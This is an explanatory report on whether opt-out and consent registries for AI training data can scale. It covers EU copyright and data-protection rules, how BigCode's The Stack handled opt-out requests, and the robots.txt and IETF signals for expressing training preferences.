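# Opt-out and consent registries for AI training data, and whether they can scale to web-scale corpora

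## What a consent registry is and what it must do

A consent registry is a list that records whether AI developers may train models on particular material, such as a photograph, a website or a folder of code. It is stored separately from the material, and people who build datasets can query it before they use what they have gathered. Entries are usually refusals, but a registry can also record permissions. CommonsDB, for example, covers 6.5 million open works, according to Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives a large sample of the web every month.

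Open code projects have run such lists since 2022, when the BigCode research collaboration released The Stack, a very large collection of public source code, and let programmers ask to have their code removed. Common Crawl began publishing the legal opt-out requests it receives in 2025. In July 2026, a European Commission study found that an EU-wide registry for copyright holders would be feasible. It proposed starting with a pilot, with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). Whether a registry can work for the much larger corpora used to train the strongest AI models depends a good deal on how developers assemble them.

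### How a training corpus is made

A training corpus is all the text, code, images or other data on which a developer trains a model. Building one usually starts with a crawler, a program that fetches and saves a page, collects its links and follows them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, distinguishes targeted from untargeted scraping in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Targeted scraping follows criteria, such as a language or a set of addresses. In untargeted scraping, the crawler follows every link it finds, so a short starting list can grow into a large portion of the internet, and the organisation running the crawler may have only a limited idea of whose personal data it holds.

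The saved pages go into an archive. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes one that took two weeks to gather and holds about 85 tebibytes of compressed page captures, plus 6 tebibytes of files containing only extracted text. Many developers can start from the same archive, and they keep their own copies. A page that its author deletes in September can therefore remain in many datasets built from the August crawl.

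Raw captures make poor training material, so developers then filter them and remove duplicates. Most developers keep the details to themselves, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discloses them. For *The Stack v3*, the current version of its code collection, the builders downloaded one snapshot of each repository (a project folder on the code-hosting site GitHub), detected the licences and dropped files under restrictive ones. They also removed files with too few alphabetic characters or more than 100,000 lines, and replaced emails, passwords and similar details with placeholders.

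To find duplicates, they treated each file as a set of overlapping five-token runs, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Two files' Jaccard similarity is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Files with an estimated similarity of 0.7 or more went into the same cluster, and Hugging Face kept one file per cluster for the training version, choosing first by the repository's GitHub stars. This complicates consent because, if a popular project copied a little-known programmer's script, the remaining copy is under the popular project's name.

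Developers then mix sources in chosen proportions. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2024) added GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project, with the discussion around them), data-science notebooks and documentation to the code, and trained their models on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens. These models have at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

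Training is the last step and is hard to undo, so a registry check is most useful before it begins. It adjusts the model's parameters to predict the data, and leaves no file in the model that an engineer could find and delete. The EDPB considers that developers cannot easily remove personal data from a trained model with current techniques.

### Opt-outs, licences and signals

An opt-out rule lets developers use material unless someone entitled to object has done so, while an opt-in rule requires them to first get agreement from someone entitled to give it. Both rules prohibit use when that person objects. They differ when the person says nothing, which is the case for nearly everyone whose material is in a corpus drawn from the open web.

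A licence is a third thing, a permission that the owner grants on stated terms, perhaps for payment or perhaps to anyone who gives credit. Open-source licences are of the second kind, and programmers disagree about whether they already amount to consent. In a discussion on The Stack's own page, *Opt-out form*, one user complained that the dataset should have been opt-in from the start, while another defended it as a practical middle ground. On the forum of the NixOS software project, in *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor who objected to the dataset was asked why they would contribute to a project under the MIT licence, which grants permission to anyone who obtains a copy. The main question is whether permission for any use covers a use that nobody had in mind when they gave it. The Stack v3 also includes files in which its builders found no licence. The argument from open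 licensing doesn't apply to those files, and opting out is the programmer's main way to control their use.

A registry also differs from a signal, which is a machine-readable statement of preference on a site or in a file, such as a line in robots.txt (the file that tells crawlers what they may fetch). Signals are easy to add, and a crawler can read them on arrival, but they can be lost when content is copied. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a blog post on the Commission study, describes how files spread across the web without their metadata, beyond the owner's control. It proposes a registry that holds a code computed from the content. A developer who finds a copy anywhere can recompute the code and look it up, and the owner can change the preference later by editing one record. These advantages come more from the content code than from the registry, because a registry that lists only web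 domains will miss a copy on another site, just as robots.txt does.

Two people may want to make an entry for the same item. Suppose a photographer takes a portrait of a nurse, and a hospital puts it on its website with the nurse's name. The photographer, who kept the copyright, is the rightsholder. The nurse is the data subject, the person the data is about. The photographer might be happy to sell the picture for AI training while the nurse objects, or the reverse, and neither of them controls the hospital's robots.txt.

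### The EU rules behind the two kinds of objection

The photographer's position comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 4(3) withdraws that freedom where the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is public online. The rightsholder doesn't have to give reasons for this rights reservation. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, the European Commission interprets this to mean that providers of general-purpose AI models need the rightsholder's authorisation to mine a reserved work.

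The nurse has to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives weaker protection. Private companies that scrape the web for training mostly invoke their "legitimate interest" as the legal basis because, as the EDPB points out, they have no relationship with the people concerned and could hardly collect consent from each. Article 21, the *Right to object*, lets a person object to processing on that basis "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop, unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. If no overriding grounds remain, the person also has a right to deletion under Article 17(1)(c), as the EDPB's *One-stop-shop case digest on the right to object and right to erasure* (2023) explains. Registries are also affected by a rule that a company with no need to identify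 the people in its data does not have to start identifying them to honour an erasure request, unless the person supplies the information that makes it possible.

Some developers offer more than this. Meta let users and non-users alike opt out of AI training unconditionally, which Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, notes is more than Article 21 expressly requires. The Commission's pending reform of the GDPR would have required developers in general to offer an unconditional opt-out, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025). The member states' version, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), refers instead to the existing Article 21 right. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reads this as securing the right for all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The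 privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), replies that the reference adds nothing because the right applies anyway, which is correct for training based on legitimate interest. Neither version is law yet, and the conditional right stands until negotiations finish. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations must wait for the European Parliament's position, which KIberblick expects in February 2027.

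### Five operations

Five things must happen for a registry to have any effect, whatever the law behind it, and the portrait shows what each involves.

First, someone has to record which picture the request covers, who is asking, what they refuse and from what date. Someone must then check the requester. A stranger should not be able to withdraw the photographer's work from the market, and even honest requesters may lack authority. The NixOS contributor lacked it because the project's repositories belonged to an organisation account, and only its administrators could ask for their removal. The nurse would instead have to prove that the face is hers.

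The third operation is matching, in which a dataset builder searches the corpus for the registered item. The hospital's copy may be easy to find, but a cropped version on a news site, with no caption, is harder. Fourth, the builder removes the matches and has to decide whether removal covers only the working dataset or extends to the archive behind it, earlier releases, and models already trained on the picture.

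Last, the builder has to show that all this took place. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate their compliance, and the EDPB concedes that it is "not obvious" how they can do so with scraped data, because it is hard to determine exactly which people are in a dataset. A company can log every deletion it made, but it is harder to prove that it missed no copies.

Responsibility for the five tasks is split. In the Commission study's design, as Wolters Kluwer describes it, rightsholders compute a code, create a record and attach their opt-out to it. Developers obtain content, compute its code and query the registry. The registry's operator can handle recording, checking and queries, but removal happens on other people's machines, so the operator could do its part perfectly without any image being removed from a corpus.

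Losses at each stage also multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the people who would object register, matching finds 90% of their material, and the developers who consult the registry account for half of all training. If these shares are independent, the registry gives effect to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 9%, of people's objections. Perfect matching would raise that only to 10%, so in this example the money would be better spent on coverage (the share of the people or works concerned that a registry reaches) or on getting more developers to take part.

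### Size and traceability

Code is where registries have had the longest trial, so it helps to know how a code corpus compares with a web archive.

| | The Stack v3, full corpus | Common Crawl, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 43.9 billion file entries in 224 million repositories | 2.17 billion pages |
| Uncompressed size | 113.7 terabytes | 361.4 tebibytes (about 397 terabytes) |
| What the index or metadata holds | account and repository name, repository number, exact version, detected licences | host, language, file type, fetch status, pointer to the stored page |

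The difference in bulk is smaller than "web-scale" suggests. The web archive is about three and a half times larger in bytes, and the code corpus actually has more items. Of its file entries, 28.3 billion are stubs without content, but the remaining 15.6 billion still outnumber the pages seven to one. (The web does keep growing on the developer's side. The ten archives from January to October 2026 add up to some 21 billion page captures, many of them repeat visits to the same addresses.)

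The last row of the table matters more. Every repository in The Stack v3 carries the name of a GitHub account, so a programmer can search for a username to see what the corpus contains. The account holder may not have written all the code, as the NixOS case shows, but there is at least somebody to ask. The Common Crawl index, as Hugging Face describes it, identifies the host a page came from but has no field for an owner. The August archive drew on 33.1 million registered domains, with an average of about 65 pages each. A domain may be one person's blog or a forum with a million members, and a single forum page can hold the words of thirty people under pseudonyms, along with a paragraph that one of them pasted from a newspaper.

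Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, start with web data of this kind. They also license and buy material, use what their own users write, and generate synthetic data with other models. They seldom itemise any of it. EU law now requires a public summary of training content, but for scraped material the European Commission asks only for a list of the top 10% of domains, and less from small companies. A developer that had scraped every domain in Common Crawl's August archive could list 3.3 million and leave out nearly 30 million, so the owner of a small website probably couldn't tell from the list whether they had anything to opt out of.

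## How opting out works in an open code dataset: The Stack

Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow launched BigCode in September 2022 and released the first version of The Stack a month later, with 3.1 terabytes of GitHub code in 30 programming languages. The accompanying paper, *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022), described how programmers could get their code removed. BigCode has changed the procedure since then, but has always used GitHub accounts to determine whose code is whose.

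### From username to removal

A developer starts at BigCode's lookup page, *Am I in The Stack?*, picks a version of the dataset from a menu, and types in a GitHub username. The page lists the repositories in that version under that username. For v2, each result links to Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code from which BigCode built that version, so the developer can see when the archive captured the repository. If the search finds nothing, the page displays "No, your code is not in The Stack." This message can be wrong, because the search only compares account names and misses copies of the developer's code in other people's repositories.

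If there are results, the page adds a link to a pre-filled request. The request is a GitHub "issue", the kind of public post programmers use to report bugs, and it lists the repositories found. The developer deletes the lines for anything that can stay in the dataset, or writes "all" to withdraw everything, then posts the issue. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) puts the effort at two clicks for someone already logged in.

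The posted request also lets BigCode check ownership. GitHub shows which account opened an issue, and every repository's address begins with its owner's account name, so BigCode only has to see whether the two match. Hughes and colleagues explain that they copied GitHub's rule, under which a repository's owner decides what happens to it. Checking therefore takes almost no work, but a programmer who contributed to somebody else's repository has to persuade the owner to make the request, the step at which the NixOS contributor got stuck.

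BigCode then stores the request along with pointers to the code, so it can leave those repositories out of later versions. The current version doesn't change, so the developer has to wait for the next release, and anyone who already has a copy of the dataset has to replace it.

The original procedure in 2022 was slower. Developers filled in a form with their username and the email address linked to their GitHub activity. BigCode then invited them to a private repository, where they opened an issue to prove that they owned the account, and a team member checked the request by hand. They had to withdraw all their public repositories or none. BigCode simplified the procedure in March 2023, when it released v1.2. For v3, Hugging Face still sends developers to the lookup page and the GitHub instructions.

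Moving from private to public requests made opting out riskier for people whose code contained personal information. Some of the people who opted out in the first stage told BigCode that their code contained such information and that they didn't want it exposed. A public request names the repository, so anyone who reads it can look for the file in older copies of the dataset, which still contain it. BigCode does offer an email address for people worried about specific data of this kind. But public requests also let outsiders count them, and without those counts there would be much less to report about how the scheme has worked.

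### What a developer can withdraw

Developers can withdraw all or some of their repositories. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, they can also ask BigCode to remove commits (the recorded changes that make up a project's history) and GitHub issues. BigCode needed these extra categories because it had begun to publish more than code. Along with v1.2, it released 54 gigabytes of issues, which are mostly conversation and help train coding assistants, and it applied the opt-outs to those too.

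The pre-filled request also has a line for Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The same check seems unable to verify these requests, since a GitHub login doesn't show who owns a Stack Overflow account. BigCode doesn't seem to have applied this opt-out to StarCoder2, its 2024 family of code models, though the line may have been added to the form later. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* includes a table of the cleaning steps applied to each source. Opt-outs covered only GitHub data, which included source code, pull requests, issues and some of the notebooks. They did not cover the training data from Stack Exchange (the network that includes Stack Overflow), documentation, Wikipedia or scientific papers.

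Hugging Face left issues, pull requests and repository history out of v3, so people can only choose which repositories to withdraw. Kocetkov and colleagues had hoped to let people withdraw individual files, or repositories they had contributed to without owning, but the procedure still works by repository and owner.

### How many people have asked

*SantaCoder* (2023), the report on BigCode's first model, states that nine people had asked to opt out by the first cut-off. The licence filter had already excluded 161 of their 299 repositories, so the opt-out itself removed 138. By the time BigCode processed the data for its next model, StarCoder, in early 2023, 44 people had asked.

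| Release | Requests applied up to | Accounts | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1.1 (December 2022) | 31 October or 15 November 2022 | 9 | 138 repositories |
| v1.2 (March 2023) | 9 February 2023 | 44 in total | their repositories, number not given |
| StarCoder2 training data | 20 November 2023 | 91 | 1,561 repositories, 22,066 code files |
| v1.3 (2026) | 29 July 2026 | not given | opted-out repositories, and those of accounts no longer on GitHub |

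(The two dates for v1.1 come from *SantaCoder* and from the dataset's changelog, which disagree.)

Opt-outs removed only about one file for every 30,000 that BigCode scanned for malware while preparing StarCoder2's data. BigCode scanned 654 million files and deleted 59,442 of them as malware, almost three times as many as it removed for opt-outs.

Opt-out requests increased later. A participant in the forum thread *Opt-out form* counted over 1,700 on GitHub. If BigCode had handled every valid request by November 2023, when it removed the code of 91 accounts, the great majority of the 1,700 must have come afterwards. The accounts that opted out before StarCoder2 had about 17 repositories each. At that rate, 1,700 requests would cover only about 29,000 repositories, or roughly one in 8,000 of the 224 million in v3.

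Developers who haven't opted out don't necessarily agree to the use of their code. Between January and March 2023, BigCode members ran interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly in North America and Europe. Hughes and colleagues report that most participants felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and that none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But the team recruited them through a research institute, an open-data event and a Mozilla festival, and people in those circles probably like open datasets more than the average programmer does. Unlike most GitHub users, the participants had also just had the project explained to them.

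People who opted out during the first stage gave BigCode their reasons. Some wanted an opt-in system, and some thought it unfair to use their code without paying. Others feared legal liability if a model's output were traced back to them. A few believed their code was too bad to train on. Only the objection about payment, and perhaps the one about opt-in, is about AI developers taking something from programmers. Those worried about the quality of their code might be just as happy if BigCode got better at filtering out bad code.

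### The three-month plan

Kocetkov and colleagues planned to update the dataset every three months, but said the volume of requests might change the schedule. BigCode's *Milestones* dates v1.1 to 1 December 2022, five weeks after the original release, and v1.2 followed in March 2023.

After that, v1 received no update for more than three years. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* gives 9 February 2023 as the last date for requests applied in v1.2. The next release, v1.3, left out repositories whose owners had opted out before 29 July 2026. So if a programmer posted a request on 10 February 2023, their code stayed in the newest release of v1 for almost three and a half years. The original plan would have produced about 13 updates in that time. The participant who counted the 1,700 requests also remarked that BigCode didn't seem to have acted on the earliest ones, because the code was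 still there, as one would expect for v1 given the gap between releases.

Meanwhile, BigCode continued to process opt-outs by removing code from v2, which it was developing. But many people kept using v1, and Hugging Face still counted about 20,100 monthly downloads of its deduplicated edition in the summer of 2026. BigCode had planned to stop distributing the dataset in its current form and restrict its terms, including for training new models, if it could no longer maintain it. Instead, v1.2 stayed online under the old terms without being maintained.

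The Stack v1.3 also dropped the repositories of users and organisations that had left GitHub. This fixed a gap in the procedure, since people who have closed their accounts can't post requests from them. The gap was worse in v2 because Software Heritage keeps copies of repositories after their owners delete them. BigCode warns on the lookup page that some of the code may no longer be on GitHub. A programmer could delete a project, close the account, and still have code in the dataset with no way to pass the ownership check.

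For v3, Hugging Face applied existing opt-out requests before release, and it removes newly opted-out repositories before each patch release. It has not committed to an interval between patches. The changelog at launch listed only v3.0, so a developer who found their code in v3 that July could not know when an opt-out would take effect.

BigCode handled the timing better before it trained StarCoder2. It announced the training run on the social network X, added v2's repositories to the lookup page, and gave developers until 20 November 2023 to object. Developers could check the list and opt out before StarCoder2 was trained on their code. But a post on X mainly reaches people who already follow the project. Still, notice before training offers protection that a patch release can't, because others may already have trained on the earlier version by the time the patch comes out.

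### The complaint about v2.0.1

When an opt-out request comes in after the deadline, the code can be removed from a later version of the dataset but remain in an earlier one. In *Legal issue(s)*, a report on the dataset's discussion page, a programmer named arborelia found that several repositories were gone from v2.1. But Hugging Face was still distributing v2.0.1, which contained them, and BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on that version. The programmer posted the same complaint on StarCoder's page and demanded that Hugging Face withdraw both the dataset and the model.

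The claim about training is correct, as BigCode states on the lookup page that StarCoder2 used v2.0.1. It is less clear that this broke a promise. BigCode had announced a cut-off and could not train on a cleaned version before it existed. Arborelia's complaint was about requests from "the last year", which suggests that many of them missed the cut-off.

The complaint about distribution is harder to answer. BigCode had processed the request and made a version without the code, so there was no technical reason to keep offering the version with it. There are decent reasons for a dataset host to keep old versions, chiefly that other researchers need the exact data to reproduce a result, but then access could be limited to people who need it for that. No maintainer replied in the thread on the dataset's page. The only answer came from another user, who expected that BigCode would remove the code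 soon and offered to leave arborelia's repository out of their own training runs. (That was kind, but it meant that the opt-out depended on one stranger having read the complaint.)

### The duty to update, and its disappearance in v3

BigCode knew from the start that it couldn't delete code from copies of The Stack that people had already downloaded, so it made updating those copies a condition of access. By May 2023 users had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times, and each new opt-out made every existing copy out of date. To get access to v1, users must share their email address and username with the maintainers and accept terms of use that require them to update to "the most recent usable version specified by the maintainers". Anyone who hosts or shares the dataset must pass the same terms on to their own users.

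This design is sensible, and in principle it extends each opt-out to every copy, but it depends on the maintainers specifying a version. They were supposed to do so in a pinned discussion thread and notify users by email. As late as December 2025, the thread, *Latest version of The Stack*, opened by lvwerra, contained a sentence about its purpose but no version number. The only reply was from a user advertising an expanded 1.4-terabyte edition of the dataset.

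The long gap after v1.2 also weakened the duty to use the latest version. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model built with part of StarCoderData, the cleaned code that BigCode had prepared from v1.2 for StarCoder. The model's builders note that the data reflects opt-outs up to 9 February 2023, and add that regular updates to The Stack ensure "ongoing respect for contributors' opt-out preferences". By then the opt-out list was three years old. Yet the team may have complied fully with the terms, because v1.2 was still the newest release of v1 in March 2026.

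It is also unclear whether the duty extends to trained models. In the thread *Queries for the latest usable version*, kiyono asked whether developers must retrain a model from scratch when a new version comes out, and what happens to public models trained on the old one. Nobody in the thread answered. The terms cover a user's "own version of The Stack", which most naturally means the files. On that reading, a developer could train a model, delete the old data when an update arrives, and keep the model.

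For v3, Hugging Face appears to have dropped even the duty to replace old files with a later version, since its published conditions don't list one. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Hugging Face released the dataset under the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which allows commercial and non-commercial use with credit to the source. Users must also respect the licences of the original code. Someone who downloaded v3.0 in July 2026 can apparently still train on it in 2030, including on repositories that their owners withdrew in the first week.

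This matters more with v3 because the dataset now contains the text of the files. For v2, BigCode published file identifiers, and users fetched the text from Software Heritage. Including the text makes training much more convenient, but an old copy is now complete and will keep working whatever the maintainer or the archive does. The full corpus, unlike the smaller training edition, also leaves personal data unredacted, so it may include passwords and email addresses from repositories whose owners have since opted out.

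### Code without a licence

Hughes and colleagues describe the original approach as lying between implicit and explicit consent. BigCode took an open-source licence as some evidence that programmers were willing to have their code used for training, and added the opt-out for those who had not meant the licence to cover this. It therefore left out of v1 every repository in which its software detected no licence, about 112.5 million out of 137.4 million (82%).

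From v2 onwards, the builders kept files with no detected licence, so the only sign of consent is that the author hasn't objected, quite possibly because they have never heard of The Stack. It seems strange to treat a missing licence as a permissive one. Perhaps many of these authors forgot to add a licence and wouldn't mind, and the detection software surely misses some licences, but nobody has measured how often either happens.

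Copyleft licences allow reuse on condition that derived work carries the same licence. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* explains that the team excluded copyleft code because it was unsure how the copyleft community viewed AI training, and because there was relatively little such code. The dataset therefore leaves out code from programmers who gave conditional permission, but includes unlicensed code from programmers who gave none, unless they opt out. If uncertainty about people's wishes is a reason to exclude their code, it applies at least as strongly to the unlicensed files.

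The old filter had excluded more than half of the repositories of the first nine people to opt out before they made their requests. It had also excluded any code published without a licence by people who had never heard of the opt-out, and they lost that protection when the rule changed. From v2 on, people therefore had to rely far more on the opt-out to keep their code out of the dataset, but there was no sign that many more of them knew about it.

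A separate complaint, titled *Legal issue(s)*, makes a legal version of this point, arguing that code without a licence is "all rights reserved" and that an opt-out process is no defence against copyright infringement. That is too sweeping for the EU, where Article 4 of the copyright directive gives opt-outs legal weight. But Article 4 is about copying for analysis, and Hugging Face also republishes the files in full for anyone to download, which is harder to justify on the grounds that an author didn't opt out.

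In *Opt-out form*, Hugging Face's chief executive defended the scheme by comparing it with companies that secretly scrape all of GitHub and offer no opt-out. A critic called this a false dichotomy, since BigCode could have asked for permission. The chief executive was also open to an opt-in dataset and offered to help anyone who would lead one. The Stack is clearly better for programmers than a secret corpus, but that comparison shows only that an opt-out is better than none, not that programmers who never opted out have consented.

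### What made the scheme workable

Despite these faults, BigCode did remove the code of people who asked, and it did so with a small team, largely thanks to GitHub usernames. Developers could use their username to find their repositories and prove that the request was theirs, and BigCode could use it to identify what to delete. BigCode never had to ask for identity documents or compare file contents. It removed 1,561 repositories for StarCoder2 by filtering a list by name, which would have been about as easy for a million. However, a username only identifies code stored under it, and *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that copies in other repositories are hard to eliminate.

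The dataset's openness also helped, because people could check for their code before deciding whether to object and check again later to see whether it had been removed. arborelia independently confirmed that the code was gone from v2.1 but remained in v2.0.1. Because BigCode publishes which version each of its models used, a programmer can also work out whether a particular model's training data included their repository. Outsiders could therefore see when removals were slow, although this didn't force the maintainers to act faster.

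Finally, programmers had only one maintainer to ask, BigCode. A single request could cover SantaCoder, StarCoder and StarCoder2, plus every outside developer who took a later release, and the programmer didn't have to find out who those developers were. But this also made everyone dependent on BigCode's release schedule. When BigCode stopped updating v1 in 2023, every new request to leave it stalled, and nobody else had the authority to publish a cleaned version.

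## Deciding what an entry refers to: a site, a web address or a work

A web archive has no equivalent of the GitHub account names that BigCode relied on, so anyone building a registry for web data has to choose what an entry refers to. It could be an account, a site, a single web address or file, or a work, meaning the photograph or article itself wherever a copy appears. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU's intellectual property office sorted opt-out methods in a similar way in a study, by location, file, work or repertoire (everything one rightsholder controls), and considered none of them ideal.

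### One photograph and its copies

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a harbour on their own website, which runs on a portfolio service where they have an account. Someone copies the file to a sailing forum, and another member posts a cropped version. A third uploads the full picture, but this time the forum's software deletes the metadata, the information stored inside the file alongside the image. The table shows which copies each kind of entry would cover if the photographer made the entry and developers respected it.

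| Entry refers to | Original site | Forum copy | Cropped copy | Copy without metadata |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account on the portfolio service | Yes | No | No | No |
| The photographer's site | Yes | No | No | No |
| The picture's web address | Yes | No | No | No |
| The file, through its metadata | Yes | Yes | Only if the editing program keeps the metadata | No |
| The work | Yes | Yes | If the matching software recognises it | Yes |

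The first three rows look the same because all three entries are location-based, meaning they name where material is. They differ in how much the photographer can express. A site entry covers everything on the site in one line, including pictures not yet posted, but only the site's operator can make it. If the forum's operator refused training, the refusal would happen to protect the harbour picture but would also withdraw the posts of members who would have gladly contributed.

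With an address entry, the photographer can opt out the harbour picture and allow the rest. This requires one entry per picture, or several if the site stores it in different sizes, and new entries whenever a redesign moves the files. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) consider it unachievable for rightsholders to opt out every place where a work appears.

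A content-based entry identifies the material itself, usually through a fingerprint, a short code that is similar for similar files. It is the only kind of entry that could cover all four copies. But unlike a site, which has one operator, a work can have many owners. Hutiri and colleagues give the example of a music track with several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and perhaps a sampled artist, any of whom may later sell their rights. A work entry also treats all copies alike unless the registry adds exceptions. If the photographer has licensed the picture to an agency that sells training data, a refusal without exceptions would block the agency's copy too, whereas a refusal for the photographer's site would not.

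### Accounts

Account settings work best when the company that holds the account also trains the model. In 2026 GitHub changed its policy for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, so that it can train models on individual users' exchanges with the assistant unless they opt out in their settings. GitHub needs no registry for this because it knows who is logged in and can check the setting as it records the data. Most of that data also has no public web address that a registry could list.

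But the setting applies only to GitHub. A programmer who switches it off hasn't opted out of The Stack, and an opt-out request to BigCode has no effect on Copilot. The setting also belongs to the person using Copilot, who may not own the code. If a freelancer pastes in a client's code, the freelancer's choice applies, just as the forum member's settings would apply to the harbour picture if the forum trained a model on its posts.

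### Robots.txt

Robots.txt dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a formal specification in 2022. The operator places a text file at the root of the site with rules for named crawlers:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /photos/
```

With these lines, a site operator asks OpenAI's crawler to stay out of the photos folder. When two rules conflict, the one with the longer matching path applies, so `Allow: /photos/press/` would open that subfolder again. The operator can therefore opt out a single file, but this requires control of the site's robots.txt, which users of a portfolio service often don't have.

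The file was designed to control visits. Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*, reported in October that Google still holds that the standard covers crawling and not how content gets used. This is a problem when a company uses the same crawlers to collect pages for search and AI training, because a site that blocks them to avoid training also disappears from search. Google responded with Google-Extended, a name that operators can put on the User-agent line although it belongs to no separate crawler. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, says it lets a site refuse both the training of Google's Gemini models and "grounding", in which a model draws on web pages while it answers a question. Google-Extended doesn't cover the AI answers inside Google Search.

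Since each developer has its own names, operators have to maintain a growing list, and it can never include a crawler they haven't heard of. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, proposed a line called Content Signals that states purposes instead. A photographer who wanted to appear in search results but keep the site out of AI would write:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
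```

The asterisk in robots.txt applies to every crawler that doesn't have its own group. specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt* points out that AI providers have not yet announced support for any shared signal that separates these three uses.

### The shared training signal

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a narrower signal, for training only. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes that operators write ordinary robots.txt rules under a name that stands for a purpose. The draft's example, which Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces, refuses training for a whole site except its press kit:

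```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The odd-looking name is practical because it fits into a kind of robots.txt line that crawlers already read. Google's software skips lines it doesn't recognise, so a new kind of line would do nothing until Google updated the software. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, sees the signal's main value in sparing site owners the ever-growing list of crawlers, and thinks adoption by the largest companies could make it a de facto standard.

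Existing refusals don't carry over to the shared preference. According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, a rule for `*` never matches the new name, so even a site that blocks every crawler has to add the new lines. None of the companies was acting on the preference at the time of the announcement. Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to follow early that year. Anthropic has started building support, and OpenAI promised it "in the coming months".

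Companies will also interpret the same lines differently. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI limits its commitment to "foundational generative AI training" and keeps its existing crawler controls. Google will treat the signal as a Google-Extended refusal, which covers grounding in Gemini as well as training. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that Microsoft has separate controls for training and grounding, so a site can refuse either or both and remain eligible for Bing search results. A photographer who wants Gemini to cite the harbour picture but not learn from it can't use this signal to tell Google that.

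Microsoft's change also shows how an opt-out can lapse without its owner doing anything. The company has accepted two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs, but will stop on 1 March 2027. Rijo warns that sites relying on them will lose their opt-out unless they switch. A registry that copied preferences from websites would have to track such changes, or it would hold entries that developers no longer interpret as their owners intended.

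### The IETF's vocabulary

Kelley's proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft. The IETF's own AI Preferences group, which began work nearly two years before the October announcement, is writing two documents. One defines the uses that people can allow or refuse, and the other explains how to attach those preferences to content.

The work has gone slowly. According to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group moved its deadline for the attachment specification from August 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025 the chairs of the IETF group acknowledged that its "last call", the final check for agreement, had failed, and that they had underestimated the disagreements. By March 2026, IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials* records, they had taken many of the contentious terms out of the vocabulary. The August draft by Keller and Thomson covered only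 training and search. A third category returned the next month, in version 08 of the draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*:

| Category | Label | What it covers | State in November 2026, according to Cooper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Training | `train-ai` | Using an item to change the learned parameters of a generative model | Close to settled, some wording open |
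| AI Use | `ai-use` | Giving a generative model the item as input, unless the user supplied it directly | Disputed |
| Search | `search` | Selecting items and sending users to them, with a link and perhaps an excerpt, but no generated summary | Mostly agreed, provisionally |

Each category can have the value `y` or `n`, so `train-ai=n, search=y` refuses training and allows search. If a category is missing, the preference is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify what developers should do in that case. That leaves the choice between opt-in and opt-out to the law or the developer.

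Search was hard to define because search engines also train models. Some participants worried that sites refusing AI training would drop out of search results. Under the current text, permission for search includes using the material to train models that serve only the search application. So if the photographer allows search but refuses training, a search engine may still use the harbour picture to train a model that ranks images, but not one that generates them. The October signal has no equivalent for search, which Cooper finds notable because two of its backers, Google and Microsoft, account for almost the entire web search market.

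The dispute over AI Use is about chatbots using web pages to answer questions. A chatbot may fetch a news article and summarise it for a reader who then has no reason to visit the newspaper's site, even though no model was trained on the article. The group hasn't settled exactly what this category covers either, including whether a user who gives the chatbot a link has supplied the page "directly".

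*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) defines two ways to attach a preference to content: robots.txt, and a header that the server sends with a file. The 2025 version, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), uses the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` in both. The header suits a single picture because the crawler receives the preference with the file.

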